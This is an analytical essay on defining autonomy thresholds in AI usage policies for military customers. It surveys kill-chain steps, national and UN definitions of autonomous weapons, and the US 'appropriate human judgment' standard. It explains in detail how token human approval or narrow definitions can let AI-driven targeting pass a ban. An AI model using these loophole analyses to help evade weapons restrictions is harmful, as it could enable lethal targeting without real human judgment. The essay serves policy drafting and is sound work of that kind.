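# Defining autonomy thresholds in AI usage policies so that token human approval does not satisfy them

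## What must a ban on fully autonomous weapons define?

Companies that build large AI models set usage policies, in public terms or in contracts, that say what customers may do with the models. Some of these policies forbid "fully autonomous weapons". An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once a person has activated it, can select targets (choose particular ones) and engage them (apply force to them) without further human intervention. Armed forces also buy AI for much less autonomous work, such as sorting intelligence, and a company may be happy to sell it for that purpose. The policy therefore needs an autonomy threshold, a line between the machine assistance it permits and the machine decisions it forbids.

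A clause that says only "The customer may not use the model in fully autonomous weapons" leaves undefined four things the customer must know to obey it: which machine functions count, when a person must act, what that person must know, and how much a single approval covers.

Real companies' wording is not much longer. In February 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, refused to drop such a limit in dealings with the US Department of War (the Pentagon). In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described the forbidden weapons as systems that take people "out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* uses the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" without defining it.

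Amodei's version at least names two functions, and the verbs a definition uses affect which weapons it covers. States discuss autonomous weapons in the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The group's July 2024 draft, which the disarmament organisation Article 36 reproduced in *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) has "identify, select, and engage". On a literal reading, the extra verb narrows the category, because a weapon falls outside it if a person identifies the target.

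The one-sentence clause also leaves open when the human part must take place. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, point out that people may settle general target types as early as a system's design. The clause could be read to count an engineer's choice made years before the strike. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that such a choice cannot count, because input in earlier phases is no substitute for control at the moment of use. The clause doesn't set how much the approver, the person whose consent a rule requires before force is used, must know about the target. The approver may have watched a building for a day or seen only a map reference and a score. The clause also doesn't limit what the consent covers, which could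 be one truck or every truck of that type in a district for a week.

A ban must also define "fully". During the Anthropic dispute, the Internet Governance Project, an academic policy group, objected that the term is imprecise because weapons that decide to kill "without any human involvement" do not yet exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, holds that autonomous weapons are already in service, such as warship defences that detect and engage incoming missiles. Both can be right, depending on what counts as human involvement. A ban on weapons with no human involvement at all would cover nothing, because somebody always builds the weapon and switches it on, but a ban on weapons that need no human after activation would cover ship defences that few people want to forbid.

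### The steps of a strike

*JP 3-60* (2018), the US armed forces' doctrine on targeting, divides a fast-moving strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The "target" step combines the choice of weapon, the legal check and the approval. Anyone drafting a usage policy has to separate these, which gives a slightly different list: find, identify, select, approve, engage and assess.

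Finding a target means detecting something that might be one. Vision models, which recognise objects in pictures and video, do much of this detection. *What is the kill chain*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, says they can save up to 90% of the time an analyst spends looking for signs of the enemy in imagery. Language models are also used at this stage, to process intercepted messages.

Identification means establishing what or who something is. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made with the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional case involving types of software that, according to Airwars, advanced militaries already have. A phone enters an area under watch and sends a text in a dialect that the analyst cannot read. Software translates it, and the words "launching soon" set off an emergency procedure. A scoring system then rates the phone's owner at seven out of ten, enough to class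 him as a member of the opposing army. In this story, the chain that leads to a strike starts with a translation tool, which would not normally be called a weapon.

In the selection step, staff or software rank candidate targets and match them to weapons. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which language models generated and compared courses of action for a military operation. Blanchard and Bruun mention a US start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition to destroy a given target.

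The next step is approval. Under *JP 3-60*, staff check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and estimate the damage to anything nearby, before someone with authority approves the attack. Software can write the report that this person reads, as it does in the Airwars story. The approval process may be "much abbreviated" if the aircraft that detects a target can also hit it. In the slower, planned form of targeting, a commander approves, rejects or amends a whole draft list, so each target need not be approved separately. Both practices were in US doctrine by 2018, well before the concern about chatbots.

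In Ukraine, onboard software increasingly handles the last stretch of a drone's flight, where radio jamming is worst. Carnegie AI Safety's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* describes how the operator marks a visible target on a screen and the drone completes the attack. According to the website Trench Art, such drones can hit the target even after the operator has lost contact, and the technology reached small quadcopters at scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits autonomous navigation with cutting the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two.

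A person still chose the target, and the drone steered itself to it. But under *JP 3-60*, identification should continue during the engagement in case something changes that affects the decision, and an operator without a radio link cannot act on such a change. The Carnegie piece predicts that language models will move into the drone, as a "brain" that directs vision, flight and navigation from launch to detonation. If that happens, a company's model would be much closer to what most people picture when they read the ban.

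Assessment closes the sequence. Someone, or some software, confirms the hit, estimates the damage and may recommend another attack.

A company that sells a language model therefore sells it mostly for the steps before engagement, where it reads, translates, ranks and summarises. Because the word "weapons" draws attention to the engagement step, a clause that relies on it can barely restrict the company's own product, even where the model's output largely determines who is killed.

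### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in a weapon's use of force. A person is in the loop if the machine cannot apply force until they act, and on the loop if the machine will apply force by itself while they watch and can stop it. People are out of the loop if the machine selects and engages targets and nobody can intervene.

A weapon's category can depend on the mode it is in. Blanchard and Bruun describe two modes of the US Patriot air-defence system: a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages independently of the operator. In auto-fire, a crew that watches and can override the system is on the loop. Blanchard and Bruun would still class such a weapon as autonomous, because it needs no human input to function. But a supervised Patriot does not obviously fit Amodei's phrase, "out of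 the loop entirely", so a contract could permit a weapon that a researcher would call autonomous.

More importantly, the labels don't indicate how good a decision was. "In the loop" describes both an officer who spends an hour with the imagery and asks for a second pass by the drone, and one who clears a queue by pressing a button. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* that "'Human-in-the-loop' is not always a meaningful mitigation", since people who double-check a model's work are unlikely to catch every mistake. Conversely, a ship's crew that lets its missile defence fire by itself, but only over open sea and against objects that can only be missiles, may have exercised more judgment in setting those limits than the officer who presses the button.

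### Weapons, decision support and the law

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve and does not itself apply force. An autonomous weapon instead uses sensors to compare its surroundings with a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* stresses that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

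Blanchard and Bruun argue that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake causes harm only if a person believes its output and acts on it. The whole moral and legal difference between the two technologies therefore depends on that person. If the person loses the ability to doubt the output, the system becomes what Blanchard and Bruun call a "de facto" autonomous weapon, with an operator who passively approves what it recommends.

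International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to both. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI names three of its principles:

- Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and not at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
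- Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on it to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it proves unlawful.

All of these require a judgment about particular facts, and the ICRC insists that humans remain legally responsible for that judgment. The law lets people use machines to inform it, but how far they may rely on the output is unsettled. Blanchard and Bruun note that the long debate on autonomous weapons has hardly addressed this question, because it has usually concerned weapons that operate without a human making the judgment.

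Some reliance on AI tools is reasonable. The ICRC accepts that careful use of them may help protect civilians, for instance by gathering public information about where civilians are or by recommending a weapon that does less incidental harm. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command, told Task & Purpose that his analysts used to leave a lot of information "on the floor" because there were too few of them to process it (*AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*). A threshold that ruled out this help could leave the officer with less information.

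### Token approval

An autonomy threshold has to catch token approval, meaning a person's formal consent that could not realistically have changed the outcome. The approver may have had no time, no evidence beyond the machine's conclusion, or no real power to refuse. At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

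Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, is a related problem with a different cause. The ICRC considers it a particular danger under pressure and short deadlines. Token approval results from how the review is arranged, so even a thoroughly sceptical officer gives it when allowed only ten seconds per target. Automation bias is a habit of the reviewers, and extra time alone will not cure it, because an officer with an hour and a full file may still defer to the machine. In the Airwars story, an analyst with three minutes to review the evidence skips part of it and confirms what the score suggested. The story is fiction, so it illustrates how the two problems can combine but is not evidence of how often they do.

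The Internet Governance Project argues that the more flexible the terms of use, the more readily operators will defer to the machine. It points to police forces that relied too heavily on facial recognition and arrested the wrong people. The argument is plausible, but those cases show only that people over-trust machines, not that tighter contract language would have prevented the arrests.

People who write usage policies need to distinguish customers who break a rule from customers who comply with it while defeating its purpose. A customer who connects the model to an unsupervised drone that finds and attacks targets by itself has broken the one-sentence ban, and the company has to detect the violation and respond. If the customer instead has an officer press "approve" before each attack, the same system complies with the ban. The company would then have to reword the ban, because better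 monitoring would only find a human approval on every record.

The UN drafters anticipated this problem, and their July 2024 text extended its description of autonomous weapons to systems that "require only nominal human input after activation". The advocacy group Article 36 welcomed the line as a guard against bad-faith readings and "loopholes". The extension covers the right systems, but "nominal" is undefined, and a customer with an officer at the desk will reply that the officer's input is more than nominal.

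### An invented case

Suppose, as an invented example, that an army uses a decision-support system in which a vision model picks out possible targets from drone video and a language model writes a short justification for each. In one eight-hour shift, the system proposes 240 targets to one officer, who must approve any strike before it goes ahead. In 5% of the proposals, the person or object is not the military target the system identified, and nothing on the screen shows which proposals are wrong.

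In a sworn declaration quoted by Task & Purpose, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said US forces used AI to help strike 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours during operations against Iran in 2026. His figure covers a whole campaign, and the number of people who reviewed the targets is unknown, so it cannot be compared directly with one officer's workload.

The one-sentence clause permits everything in the invented case. The officer is in the loop for every strike, and the customer could truthfully certify this to the company that supplied the language model, even if the officer approved all 240.

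## How have governments defined an autonomous weapon, and what does each definition leave out?

A customer whose contract bans "autonomous weapons" without defining them can consult several government definitions. These differ on whether some weapons already in service count as autonomous. Three systems show how much they differ.

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the Harpy's users can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match, or breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Once its crew has switched it to automatic, the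 missile-defence gun on a warship tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself while the crew watches. The last system, the decision-support software in the invented case, proposes 240 targets to one officer in one shift.

### The US directive

The most common definition goes back to a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, according to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*. Under that directive, a weapon was autonomous if, once activated, it could "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The department's 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (usually called Directive 3000.09), drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the test is the same.

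The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself after activation. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are a subclass whose operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may do nearly everything else by itself, including finding, tracking and ranking potential targets, alerting the operator to them and timing the shot.

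A specific target group is a discrete group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class, such as a model of tank. The Harpy, sent to look for hostile radars in general, is therefore autonomous. But the same munition could count as semi-autonomous under the directive's allowance for "fire and forget" homing munitions if the operator has picked one known radar and the unit's procedures make it likely that only this radar will be in view when the seeker switches on. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous thus depends partly on how its users intend to use it, which a supplier cannot learn by inspecting the weapon.

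The ship's gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The target-proposing software is either not a weapon system, in which case the directive does not apply to it, or part of a semi-autonomous one. A semi-autonomous weapon may cue and rank targets as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select them. The definition does not require the operator to examine anything before deciding, so an officer who approves all 240 proposals has selected 240 targets under the definition.

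The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and mines, among other equipment. A mine attacks whatever sets it off, with no person involved at that moment, so it might well meet the directive's definition if read literally, but the department chose not to apply the directive to mines.

The directive requires a review of autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Some autonomous weapons are exempt, including the ship's gun, because it defends a crewed vessel against sudden or massed attacks and its targets are objects. The 2023 version added a similar exemption for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The department can accept a broad definition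 because it only determines which weapons go to review, whereas governments that expect a definition to determine what a treaty will forbid have a reason to write a narrow one.

### Definitions that almost nothing meets

British military doctrine used to reserve the word "autonomous" for a system that could understand "higher-level intent", work out from it what to do, and choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight. The Harpy fails this test because it matches signals against a library and does not understand why its commander wants the radar destroyed. The ship's gun is even further from meeting it. Britain could therefore state in 2017 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, without restricting any weapon it owned. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of most other governments,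 and Britain has since dropped it. A language model that turns a commander's written orders into tasks for a group of drones comes closer to meeting the old test than any missile does, though people would disagree about whether it "understands" the orders.

China took a different route to a similar result. Its 2018 position paper to the UN group listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

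- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
- nobody can terminate it once it has started;
- its effects are indiscriminate;
- it learns from its surroundings and develops beyond what people expected.

Most readers think a weapon must have all five characteristics on the list to qualify. The Harpy does not learn in flight and the ship's gun has an off switch, so neither qualifies. A treaty built on this list would forbid only weapons that are already unlawful under the principle of distinction, because their effects are indiscriminate, and that few commanders would want, because they could not be stopped. In 2022 China reused the characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and added an "acceptable" category, for weapons that may be highly autonomous as long as people can control and suspend them. China thereby acknowledged that other autonomous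 weapons exist, but the forbidden category is as small as before.

France separates full from partial autonomy. A fully autonomous weapon acts outside any human chain of command and can set its own objectives or change its mission without human validation. A partially autonomous one may identify and engage targets within limits set by a commander. The Harpy and the gun are both partially autonomous under this definition, so France's promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons does not cover them. A 2019 Russian working paper described autonomous weapons as unmanned technical means "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any involvement of an operator. The ordnance exception alone excludes the Harpy, which is a munition, and the operator condition excludes the gun, which has a crew.

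In each case the drafters added conditions to the basic idea of selecting and engaging targets. Because a weapon must meet every condition in a cumulative definition, each added condition can only narrow what the definition covers. The word "fully" in "fully autonomous weapons" creates the same risk, since a customer could accurately cite French or Chinese usage in its defence.

The ICRC's definition has no such conditions and covers any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, including the Harpy and the gun. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), "select and engage" definitions like this one are predominant. Such a broad definition need not lead to a ban on everything it covers, including ship defences. In a working paper of August 2026, the ICRC recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and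 restricting the others to targeting objects that are military by nature. Under this proposal, a gun that shoots down missiles would count as autonomous but still be permitted.

The table applies the wording of each definition to the three systems. Governments have not ruled on all of these cases.

| Definition | Harpy searching an area | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Software that proposes targets |
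|---|---|---|---|
| US (2023) | Autonomous, needs senior review | Autonomous but supervised, exempt from senior review | Not a weapon, or part of a semi-autonomous one |
| UK (former) | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| China (2018, 2022) | Outside the forbidden class | Outside the forbidden class | Not a weapon |
| France | Partially autonomous | Partially autonomous | Not a weapon |
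| Russia (2019) | Outside, as a munition | Outside, as it has operators | Not a weapon |
| ICRC | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not an autonomous weapon |

The entries in the last column hardly vary. Even the broadest definition excludes software that gives its result to a person, and SIPRI notes that the UN group's draft would not cover it either.

### Which targets did a person choose?

The UN group works by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Bode (2023) argues that consensus is hard to reach when China, Russia and the United States approach the subject so differently. Several states did not want a legal definition, so the group's text on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, which became paragraph 25 of its final report, is called a "characterization".

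In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS provided that a weapon still counts as an autonomous weapon even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Without that provision, almost any weapon could fall outside the definition. For example, an army could claim that whoever compiled the Harpy's library of radar signatures had chosen its targets.

By the following summer, the draft had a second sentence, which excluded a system if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack had determined the specific target or group of targets. This was meant to rule out weapons such as homing missiles, which only deliver force to something a person has picked. States then had to define the line between setting parameters and choosing a specific group of targets.

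The group's last session opened on 31 August 2026. Its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed the wording "specific target or specific group of targets", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript. Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh, following the ICRC, wanted "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that a "specific group" might let the machine pick individuals within a broader category, whereas a "group of specific targets" would mean that a person had determined every member. The Chair replied that the word "group" would then add nothing. Mexico agreed, but proposed dropping the word and leaving only "specific target or targets".

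Norway tried to clarify the phrase with examples, recorded in the United Nations transcript of 1 September. One enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target. A convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group because the tanks are together in space and time, even though nobody has singled out each one. But if the operator names enemy combatants A, B and C, who are in different parts of the battlefield, Norway understood the weapon to remain in the category, because being enemy combatants does not make them a group.

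The convoy example is easy to accept. The example with the three combatants is harder, because the operator who named them was more specific than the operator who pointed at a column of tanks. Norway's concern makes more sense given that the weapon must search for three people in three places and correctly identify each one, whereas it has to find the convoy only once.

According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair read an understanding into the record on 4 September, shortly before the adoption. Under it, a specific group is one that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they give the system only a class of targets and it determines which objects within that class to attack, the system stays in the category. The US directive draws a similar line between one formation of tanks and a model of tank. The Chair's understanding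 doesn't mention being together in space and time, so it leaves open whether A, B and C are a group.

In his Lieber Institute article, Sari argues for drawing the line at the specific target because the legal duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object on the sensor is a launcher rather than an ice-cream van. A person who has chosen the object can check it before launch, but if the weapon chooses, only the weapon can confirm what it has found. He therefore supported keeping the exclusion.

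### When must the person have chosen?

A target can change after launch, even if it was carefully chosen. Ireland warned that an operator's assessment gets worse the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels, and called the exclusion a loophole. Brazil proposed that the operator should also have determined when and in what circumstances the attack would take place.

The Chair responded on the afternoon of 31 August by adding the words "and the moment of engagement". He had in mind systems that lie dormant for a long time with their targets already set. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan and Türkiye both took the addition to mean that a system would fall outside the category only if people had determined both the target and the moment. Pakistan considered this the most important improvement in the text. Türkiye opposed it because the category would then include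 loitering munitions and fire-and-forget weapons, which pick their own moment to strike. Nigeria, and the next day Belgium, feared that the addition would exclude more systems from the category. That fear is mistaken if both conditions must hold, because two conditions are harder to meet than one.

Singapore, India and South Korea objected on practical grounds that nobody can name the moment, since when a torpedo meets its target depends on the target's course and speed. The United Kingdom added that mines and precision-guided munitions would also fail the test. States then proposed several replacements, which differ more than they appear to.

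- The United Kingdom suggested "circumstances of engagement". The operator would have to settle the conditions under which the weapon strikes, of which time is only one. Brazil, France, Norway, Ukraine and several others preferred this.
- The United States suggested "the timing of the attack". An attack is a shorter and better-defined event than an engagement, in the US view, and planners can think about its timing without knowing the exact second. Japan supported this version.
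- Singapore objected that nobody can "determine" circumstances such as a change in the weather or an enemy's reaction. Its version required people to determine the target and to "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack".

Israel wanted the reference to the moment deleted. It argued that once a person has determined the target, the critical judgment has been made, whenever the weapon strikes. It added that "circumstances" would need a qualifier to keep it from being read too broadly. China observed that armies have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War, and that their operators do not know when they will go off. It argued that requiring a person to determine the moment would therefore class many non-autonomous weapons as autonomous. China could accept the moment as a factor people may consider, depending on the operational context, but not as a condition.

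Suppose an operator sends the Harpy after one known radar and lets it circle for hours until that radar transmits. The munition stays in the category under the "moment of engagement" wording, because the operator doesn't set the time of the strike. It probably leaves the category under the US wording once the planners have fixed a period for the attack. It leaves under Singapore's wording as soon as they have considered what conditions to expect, and a paragraph in the mission plan could serve as proof of that. The wordings that are easier to apply require less of the operator. Bangladesh saw a weakness even in the strictest version, since a commander could "determine the moment" by authorising a broad period and leaving the exact time of firing to the weapon.

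On 3 September the Chair asked delegations to leave paragraph 25 alone while he worked on it, as the United Nations transcript of that day shows. In his statement for the record the next day, he explained "specific group of targets" at length but did not mention any of the additions about time or circumstances.

### The dispute over "lethal"

The group's mandate concerns "lethal" autonomous weapons, and states disagreed for years about whether that word limits the category. States that wanted to remove it argued that lethality is an effect of a weapon rather than a fixed property. The law of armed conflict protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their homes, so a weapon that only wounds people or destroys buildings can still break it.

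Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a compromise the Chair tried in September 2025. The text kept "lethal" but explained it as the capacity to cause death, and added that a system stays in the category even when someone uses it to injure people or damage objects. The December 2025 draft kept that addition.

In the final week, South Korea, the United States, Greece and others wanted the compromise to mention death or lethal force in the main sentence as well. The Chair added "with lethal force" and told delegates he needed the words to get consensus. Panama asked whether the text would now exclude an autonomous weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb. Pakistan could accept the phrase only if it described the kind of force a system can apply, since otherwise nobody would know whether a weapon met the definition until it had fired. Switzerland proposed "force"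 instead, and Brazil proposed "physical force".

China wanted a much narrower definition, limited to systems designed primarily to kill people. It gave the example of a device that marks or lights up targets and might kill somebody by accident, which its definition would exclude. The Chair answered by citing the German 88-millimetre gun, which was built to shoot at aircraft but proved very effective against tanks. Armies use weapons for purposes their designers never had in mind, and a designer's intention is hard to prove. China's test would also have helped armies avoid the definition by assembling weapons from commercial parts, such as general-purpose language models, which nobody designs to kill.

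### What the group adopted

The official adoption date is 4 September 2026, though Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) places it in the early hours of the 5th. The Chair had suspended the meeting the evening before and proposed stopping the clock. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed to the text.

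*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), also by Sari, quotes the opening of paragraph 25, which describes a lethal autonomous weapon as at least one weapon combined with "technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

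So the final version names death as a result, which the Chair had resisted on 31 August because the result is known only after the weapon has been used. The words "capable of" avoid this problem by covering any weapon that could kill, even when it only destroys a truck. In the understanding the Chair put on record, those words apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement, and neither a system's design purpose nor its primary function matters.

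Sari's legal analysis concentrates on two other choices. Earlier drafts had required the technological parts to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. In Sari's example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon under that wording, because the battery can fire without the data. The Chair said that the new wording, "operating together", means the same thing in simpler words, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a possible target, a separate program may analyse it and a launcher somewhere else may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. These parts operate together even though nobody built them as one weapon, and it may be impossible to state in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon system.

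The word "capable" widens the category again. Sari argues that, read literally, it could bring in components merely because they might contribute to identifying, selecting or engaging a target. States party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, must review the legality of new weapons under Article 36, so they might then have to review equipment that is not itself a weapon. Sari does not think this is necessarily a flaw, but he finds it unclear whether the group intended it.

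This argument matters to companies that sell language models. While the older wording was still under discussion, Australia told the group that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that feed information to an autonomous weapon. If Sari's literal reading is right, the adopted wording may cover them anyway. A model that ranks targets for an officer would still fall outside the definition, but the same model connected to a launcher that needs no officer could be one of the "technological components".

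He had also asked the group to drop the verb "identify", which it had removed in May 2025 and restored that December. He argued that people and machines share both identification and selection at many stages, so neither task can be assigned entirely to people or to machines. He also thought that the extra verb creates a loophole when a person has some small part in identifying the target, and that a broad reading of "select", which includes identification, would close it. The group kept all three verbs.

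Some of what the group cut might have helped with that problem. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final report no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, which an approver would need in order to judge a machine's proposal. References to design and development and to ethical considerations are also gone. The report is not binding, and Türkiye put on record that it regards the characterization as descriptive and the text as creating no new obligations. The report went forward to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

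The adopted text covers the Harpy when it searches an area for any hostile radar. It probably also covers the ship's gun, which can fire without human intervention and could kill an aircraft's crew. Czechia had asked for care to avoid automatically including air and missile defences, but the Chair's understanding allows no exception based on a system's main function.

The definition covers neither the target-proposing software nor an officer's approval of its proposals. An officer who approves 240 proposals in a shift still counts as determining each specific target, so a weapon that then strikes only those targets is excluded. A line about "nominal human input" in the July 2024 draft was meant to cover such cases, but it was gone by December 2025. The text distinguishes a person who picks a specific target from one who picks a class of targets, but it does not address a person who picks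 whatever the machine has already picked.

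## What does "appropriate human judgment" require?

Besides defining which weapons it covers, a rule must specify what people have to do before those weapons use force. The United States wants people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", while many other states and most campaigners want "meaningful human control". A company could borrow either phrase, but neither clearly rules out the officer who approves 240 proposals in a shift.

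### The US phrase, word by word

The phrase comes from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that they "allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

The verb "allow" makes this a requirement about the weapon. A weapon complies if a person could exercise judgment while using it, whether or not anyone does. In the invented case, the officer can read each justification and reject the proposal, so the system arguably allows judgment even if he approves everything unread. The directive separately requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to act "with appropriate care" and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement. The armed services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgment. None of these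 provisions sets a minimum time per target or lists the evidence an operator must see.

The directive names commanders as well as operators, so the judgment can come from someone far from the strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the standard requires people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, but not to control it manually. Once somebody has assessed the surroundings and decided to deploy the weapon, it "can then operate autonomously". The briefing also says the standard does not mean there is a human in the loop. A commander who studies an area and then sends the Harpy to search it for radars could therefore meet the standard before the Harpy has found anything.

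The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and US diplomats defend the omission. As Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani explain in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the US position is that the right amount of judgment varies by system, by mission and even by function within one weapon. A counter-drone system under heavy attack may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city, but the directive sets no minimum for either.

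The choice of "judgment" over "control" is also deliberate. The United States delegation's *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016) explains the choice by saying that the relationship between people and machines covers a weapon's whole development and use, not just the moment of engagement. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN group, says the key issue is making sure that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. To that end, armed forces should reduce the risk of unintended engagements and enable their personnel to exercise appropriate judgment.

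The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. That test works well for a missile that veers off and hits a bus, but less well for token approval. In the invented case, 12 of the 240 proposals are wrong. If the officer approves one of the 12, the weapon hits exactly the object he approved, and the department could argue that the engagement was intended. He meant to hit a military target, but nothing in the record would distinguish his mistake from a sound decision.

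Finally, the directive requires judgment "over the use of force", without specifying that this means over each target. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, among the uses of autonomy, selecting and engaging specific targets that the commander or operator "did not know of" when activating the weapon, and so could not have approved individually. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) accordingly states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to news reports.

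Mako and Al-Thani read the standard more strictly, as requiring that people be able to understand the system, intervene in it and override it when necessary. The directive partly supports this reading, since it requires clear procedures for switching functions off and its AI principles call for the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. But its interface rules are mostly about the machine. Operators must get "transparent feedback on system status", from which they could learn that a sensor is working but not whether the truck on the screen is a rocket launcher. Data sources must be explainable by "relevant personnel", who could be engineers and auditors rather than the officer.

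"Judgment" does have one advantage over "control" for excluding token approval. An officer who presses a button 240 times controls every strike, because none happens without him, but he may not exercise judgment in any of them. If he doesn't, he would violate a rule that required people to exercise judgment on every target, but not the directive, which requires only that the weapon allow them to.

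### Which weapons need senior review?

The standard has no minimum, so what it requires depends heavily on who applies it. For most autonomous weapons, three officials apply it before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It is applied again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

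In the first review, officials verify that the design will let people exercise appropriate judgment when the armed forces use the weapon as planned. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area its users intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for more input. The officials also check how the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and they need a preliminary legal review. By the second review, the department must have demonstrated that the interface, doctrine and training allow appropriate judgment, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

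The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode, autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, and supervised defensive weapons such as the ship's gun.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons means that adding a token approver reduces the scrutiny a weapon receives. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects its targets, however carelessly. If the army in the invented case connected its target-proposing software directly to a launcher, the result would be an autonomous weapon, and three senior officials would have to approve it twice. If the army put an officer between the software and the launcher, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review, even if the officer approved every target. Testing, legal review and the design standard would still apply.

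An approved weapon must be reviewed again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. If the weapon contains a commercial language model, the supplier may replace that model several times a year, and each time somebody must decide whether the new model is a substantial change.

Any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary for a waiver in cases of urgent military need, and the directive sets no time limit on it. The waiver covers the approvals and the checks they depend on, but not the judgment standard, which is in a separate paragraph. A weapon fielded under the waiver must therefore still allow appropriate judgment, even though no senior official has verified that it does.

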